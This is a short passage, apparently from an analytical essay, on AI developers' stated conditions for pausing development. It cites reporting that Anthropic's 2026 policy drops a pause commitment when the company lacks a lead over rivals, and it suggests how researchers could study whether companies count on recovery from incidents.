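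The companies' stated conditions for pausing concern safeguards and rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under a policy adopted in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer commit to pausing if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The reason to continue is that others will, and it would apply whether or not the public could recover from an accident. The companies may still have counted on recovery without mentioning it, since the summer's incidents did damage that people could repair.

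Researchers could test this better by comparing similar incidents in places that differ in how well they can contain the damage, to see whether developers restarted sooner where containment was stronger. They could also look for companies that raised the level of risk they would accept because a government had improved its emergency plans. Published safety policies and risk reports would be a good place to start, although a company that reasoned this way might prefer not to write it down.
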